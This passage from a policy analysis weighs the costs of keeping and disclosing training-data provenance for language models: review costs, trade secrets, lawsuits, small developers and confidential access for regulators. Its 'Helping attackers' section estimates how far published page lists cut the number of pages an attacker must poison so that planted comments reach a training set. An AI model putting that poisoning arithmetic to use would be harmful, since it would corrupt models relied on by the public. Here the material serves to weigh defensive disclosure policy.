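Having people read web pages costs far more than recording where the pages came from. If reviewers spent a minute on each of ten billion pages and worked 2,000 hours a year, the job would take about 83,000 person-years and cost €4.2 billion at €50,000 per person-year. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of the pages, reviewing those 10 million false alarms would cost €4.2 million.

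A language model could read the text more cheaply. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, one pass through Olmo 3's final mix would cost about $590,000. The model might catch claims that contradict established facts, but not the claim about the dam.

The UK government reached a similar conclusion about licences. It said that checking whether every item may be used would "likely be excessively costly and not commercially viable" for developers that get their data from other companies or the web.

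An outside audit would add to the cost. The Future Society estimated that external evaluation costs €101,000 to €410,000 per model, depending on the model's size. That estimate covers tests of how a model behaves, and there seems to be no comparable figure for an audit of training data. Such an audit would take much less time if the auditor could search an existing index instead of having to build one.

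Retraining is the most expensive remedy, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing the effects of poisoned pretraining data may require starting from scratch. The Future Society's figures of €61 million to €2 billion are an upper limit on the cost, because they include chips the developer would already own. It estimated a total investment of €457 million for GPT-4, of which energy was less than €2 million. But chips used for retraining cannot train new models at the same time, which may be the larger loss for a company racing its competitors.

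### Trade secrets

No source estimates the value of the trade secrets a developer would lose. The UK government considers it plausible that some large companies would delay or avoid releasing models in Britain if they had to reveal proprietary datasets. It also notes that nobody has withdrawn a model from the EU in response to the EU's transparency rules. Meta canceled the European release of a Llama model in 2024, but it blamed unpredictable regulation in general, and the duty to publish training-data summaries had not yet taken effect.

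The same assessment puts worldwide revenue from selling AI training datasets at £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1% of global investment in AI. Bought data is evidently a small part of what developers spend. The revenue figure does not measure the value of a developer's secret choice of data, since companies do not sell their best selections.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that a complete summary would expose no real secrets, because all the big developers train on much the same public web. If so, their lists of scraped domains should be nearly identical. Open Future campaigns for more disclosure, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim will be easy to test once two large companies publish their lists.

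Even if the lists matched, the companies could still differ in how they filter and mix the text. Olmo 3's developers discarded about 96% of the documents they started with, and a rival could work out much of their method from a full list of the surviving pages. A list of domains would reveal far less. The trade-secret objection is therefore a strong argument against publishing source records but a weak one against the EU's summary.

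Small open developers wrote most of the best-graded summaries, but critics can fairly object that these developers had already released their data and so lost no secrets by describing it. Apertus and Hugging Face show that the staff time is manageable, not how much a company with exclusive data would lose by disclosing. However, the template requires very little information about licensed and private data, so such a company can comply and still keep most of its secrets.

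Crowell & Moring points out that California's AB 2013 has no provisions protecting trade secrets, which helps explain why xAI built its lawsuit around trade secret claims.

### Lawsuits

Naming a dataset can lead to a lawsuit. In September 2025 the novelists Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple over its use of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025) reports that their complaint relied on Apple's disclosure that it had trained on the RedPajama dataset. Hugging Face, which hosts RedPajama, had stated until April 2024 that the dataset included Books3, a collection of pirated books, so the novelists could link Apple to Books3 using only these two statements.

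Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With AI Copyright Lawsuit Filed by ‘Lady Emily’ Author* describes a third suit, which cites RedPajama, C4 and the Pile as datasets that Apple had acknowledged using. A developer that wrote only "publicly available data" would have given these plaintiffs much less evidence.

Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, as Publishers Weekly's *Apple Sued by Authors for Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports. For a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine for an inadequate summary of training data would be $300 million, a fifth of that settlement. A company with something to hide may therefore risk the fine for a vague summary rather than disclose details that could lead to a lawsuit.

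The settlement concerned pirated books, so it is a poor guide to what a developer would owe for training on ordinary web pages. It still gives companies a reason to be vague about all their training data, because they may not know what their older datasets contain. Open Future suggests that companies also delayed in 2025 because each was waiting for another to publish the first full summary.

Disclosure might also reduce some legal costs. The UK government heard that both sides in these disputes spend "huge and prohibitive sums" on discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, and it thinks better public information could reduce this spending. But only companies that would have been sued anyway would save money.

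The same incentive can discourage developers from keeping private records. A court can order a company to hand over its source records, and a list of addresses that helps an investigator find the claim about the dam would also help a publisher count its articles. Longpre and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that disclose their data, which would matter most here. Without it, a company's lawyers may advise against keeping records that its security staff want.

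### Data of unknown origin

A developer might also have to give up data whose source it cannot establish. The summary for Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative, 2026) reports that the developers filtered image data to respect robots.txt and, where applicable, to remove personal information. It does not state how much data this removed or whether the model performed worse as a result.

How much training data a developer loses depends on what a rule counts as a known origin. Every page from Common Crawl comes with an address and a capture time, so a rule that required only those would exclude almost none of it. Requiring a named author would exclude most of the web.

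Having to establish each dataset's licence would be a moderate burden for developers. Hosting sites omitted the licence for most of the fine-tuning datasets that the Data Provenance Initiative checked. A developer that rejected all of those datasets would lose most of its options, but it could often find the missing licence by going back to the dataset's creator.

Buying replacement data would cost more than developers spend now. The Publishers Association, whose members would receive the money, cited a report to the UK government that put licensing at 0.1% of developers' budgets. Licensed data would not necessarily be more accurate, since a newspaper's archive can contain the same false comment as its website.

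### Small developers

Fixed costs take up a larger share of the budget for cheap models. Documentation that costs €30,000 is 0.05% of a €61 million budget but 3% of a €1 million one. CCIA's *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025) argues that fixed costs, and the extra costs of complying with each country's rules, weaken competition. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, opposes heavier regulation, but these figures support its argument about fixed costs. A common form accepted in several countries would save small firms more than it would save large ones.

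Exempting small firms altogether would leave little of the industry covered. The UK Intellectual Property Office reports that 96% of British AI firms have fewer than 250 employees, although most of them probably do not train large models.

The EU instead lets small firms publish a shorter list of websites. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* gives figures for FineWeb, a public dataset with pages from about 4 million domains. A large provider that had crawled the same data itself would have to list 400,000 domains, while a small firm would have to list only 1,000, which supplied 13% of the pages.

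Letting a small firm list only its top 1,000 domains saves it almost no work, because a program that can rank 1,000 domains can rank 400,000. Readers lose a lot of information, since the list can leave out a propaganda site that ranks below the top 1,000. The Commission's decision to let one summary cover several models with identical content is more sensible, because it saves staff time without hiding anything.

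Documentation can also benefit developers. Hugging Face told the UK government that the best-documented datasets on its site are also the most downloaded. Popularity may lead to better documentation rather than the reverse, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing data. Still, a small developer that wants others to use its work has some reason to document it well.

### Helping attackers

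Published sources can help someone choose where to plant false text. The attacks Carlini and colleagues described relied on public lists of image addresses and on Wikipedia's predictable snapshots. Graf and colleagues also assume that an attacker can run published filtering software on a comment before posting it.

Their survival rates give an idea of how much a published list of pages could help. Suppose an attacker wants 250 planted comments to reach a training set:

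| What the attacker knows | Calculation | Pages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the pages | 250 ÷ 0.0013 | About 190,000 |
| Which pages have comments | 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) | About 6,300 |
| Which pages passed the filters last time | 250 ÷ 0.719 | About 350 |

The last row assumes that the crawler returns to every page and that the page passes the filters again, so the real number would be higher. Anyone can see which pages have comments, so the developer's list would account for the fall from 6,300 to 350, a reduction by a factor of 18 for the attacker.

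Other disclosures carry much less risk. Attackers already know that developers use Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Naming Common Crawl's March 2026 snapshot cannot help anyone poison it, because that crawl is over. techUK, a trade association, told the UK government that disclosure rules could undermine the security of AI systems. Its warning was reasonable for page lists and filter settings but not for snapshot names.

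Secrecy also weakens security, because researchers cannot find poisoned pages in a collection they cannot see. Carlini and colleagues were able to warn the maintainers of ten datasets because they could examine the data.

### Confidential disclosure

A developer could avoid many of these costs by showing detailed records only to a regulator or an approved investigator. Some respondents to the UK consultation proposed two levels of disclosure: a public list of datasets, and details of individual works on request. They compared the second level to a person's right to ask a company for the data it holds about them.

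A request about false content would have to identify a claim instead of a work. A resident could report the chatbot's answer about the dam, and the regulator could ask the developer to search its text for that claim and hand over the matching source records. The developer would reveal a dozen pages to the regulator instead of ten billion, and rivals and attackers would learn nothing.

The EU already has part of this arrangement. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* lists a duty to document a model and its training data, separate from the public summary, and the AI Office can demand documents. Neither the documentation duty nor the summary clearly requires a record for every page, so a developer might have no record of the dam claim's source if the office asked for it.

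Confidential disclosure also has drawbacks. A regulator needs engineers who can search billions of documents, and the UK government admits it is unclear how it would fund new regulatory duties. If the regulator collected complete records from several developers, one break-in could give an attacker all of their page lists. Leaving the records with each developer would reduce that danger, but the regulator would have to trust each developer to search them honestly and completely.

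The public would also have to trust the regulator. Journalists and researchers could not repeat its search or look for falsehoods it had ignored, and a government might prefer not to investigate its own propaganda. Confidentiality also would not fully protect developers from lawsuits, since a court could still order them to produce the same records.

### Cost and benefit

The cost of a measure is a poor guide to how much it helps against false content. The table uses the estimates above, most of which are rough:

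| Measure | Main cost | What it adds against falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 disclosure | Probably less than an EU summary | Almost nothing |
| EU public summary | Perhaps €33,000 in staff time, plus some legal risk | Can reveal known propaganda sites, if the provider lists its domains |
| Snapshot name on a data card | A few minutes | Narrows a search to one crawl |
| Private source records | $600 to $15,000 a year for storage, plus perhaps €425,000 to adapt the software | Let the developer trace a claim and investigate suspicious sites before training |
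| Confidential access for a regulator | The same records, plus the regulator's staff | Lets an outsider trace a reported claim |
| Published source records | The same records, plus lawsuits, lost secrets and help to attackers | Let anyone trace a claim, if the text is available too |
| Checking C2PA signatures | No published estimate | Identifies the signer of the few files that have a signature |
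| A model reading every page | About $590,000 per pass | Catches claims that contradict established facts |
| People reading 10 million flagged pages | About €4.2 million | Catches more, if reviewers can check the facts |
| Retraining from scratch | Up to €61 million to €2 billion | Removes the source's influence, though the false answer may remain |

Private source records offer the best value of these measures, because they make both checking and tracing cheaper. Provenance could plausibly be prohibitively expensive if developers had to identify every copyright owner or publish every address, but not if they only had to keep the addresses, dates and hashes that their crawlers have already collected.
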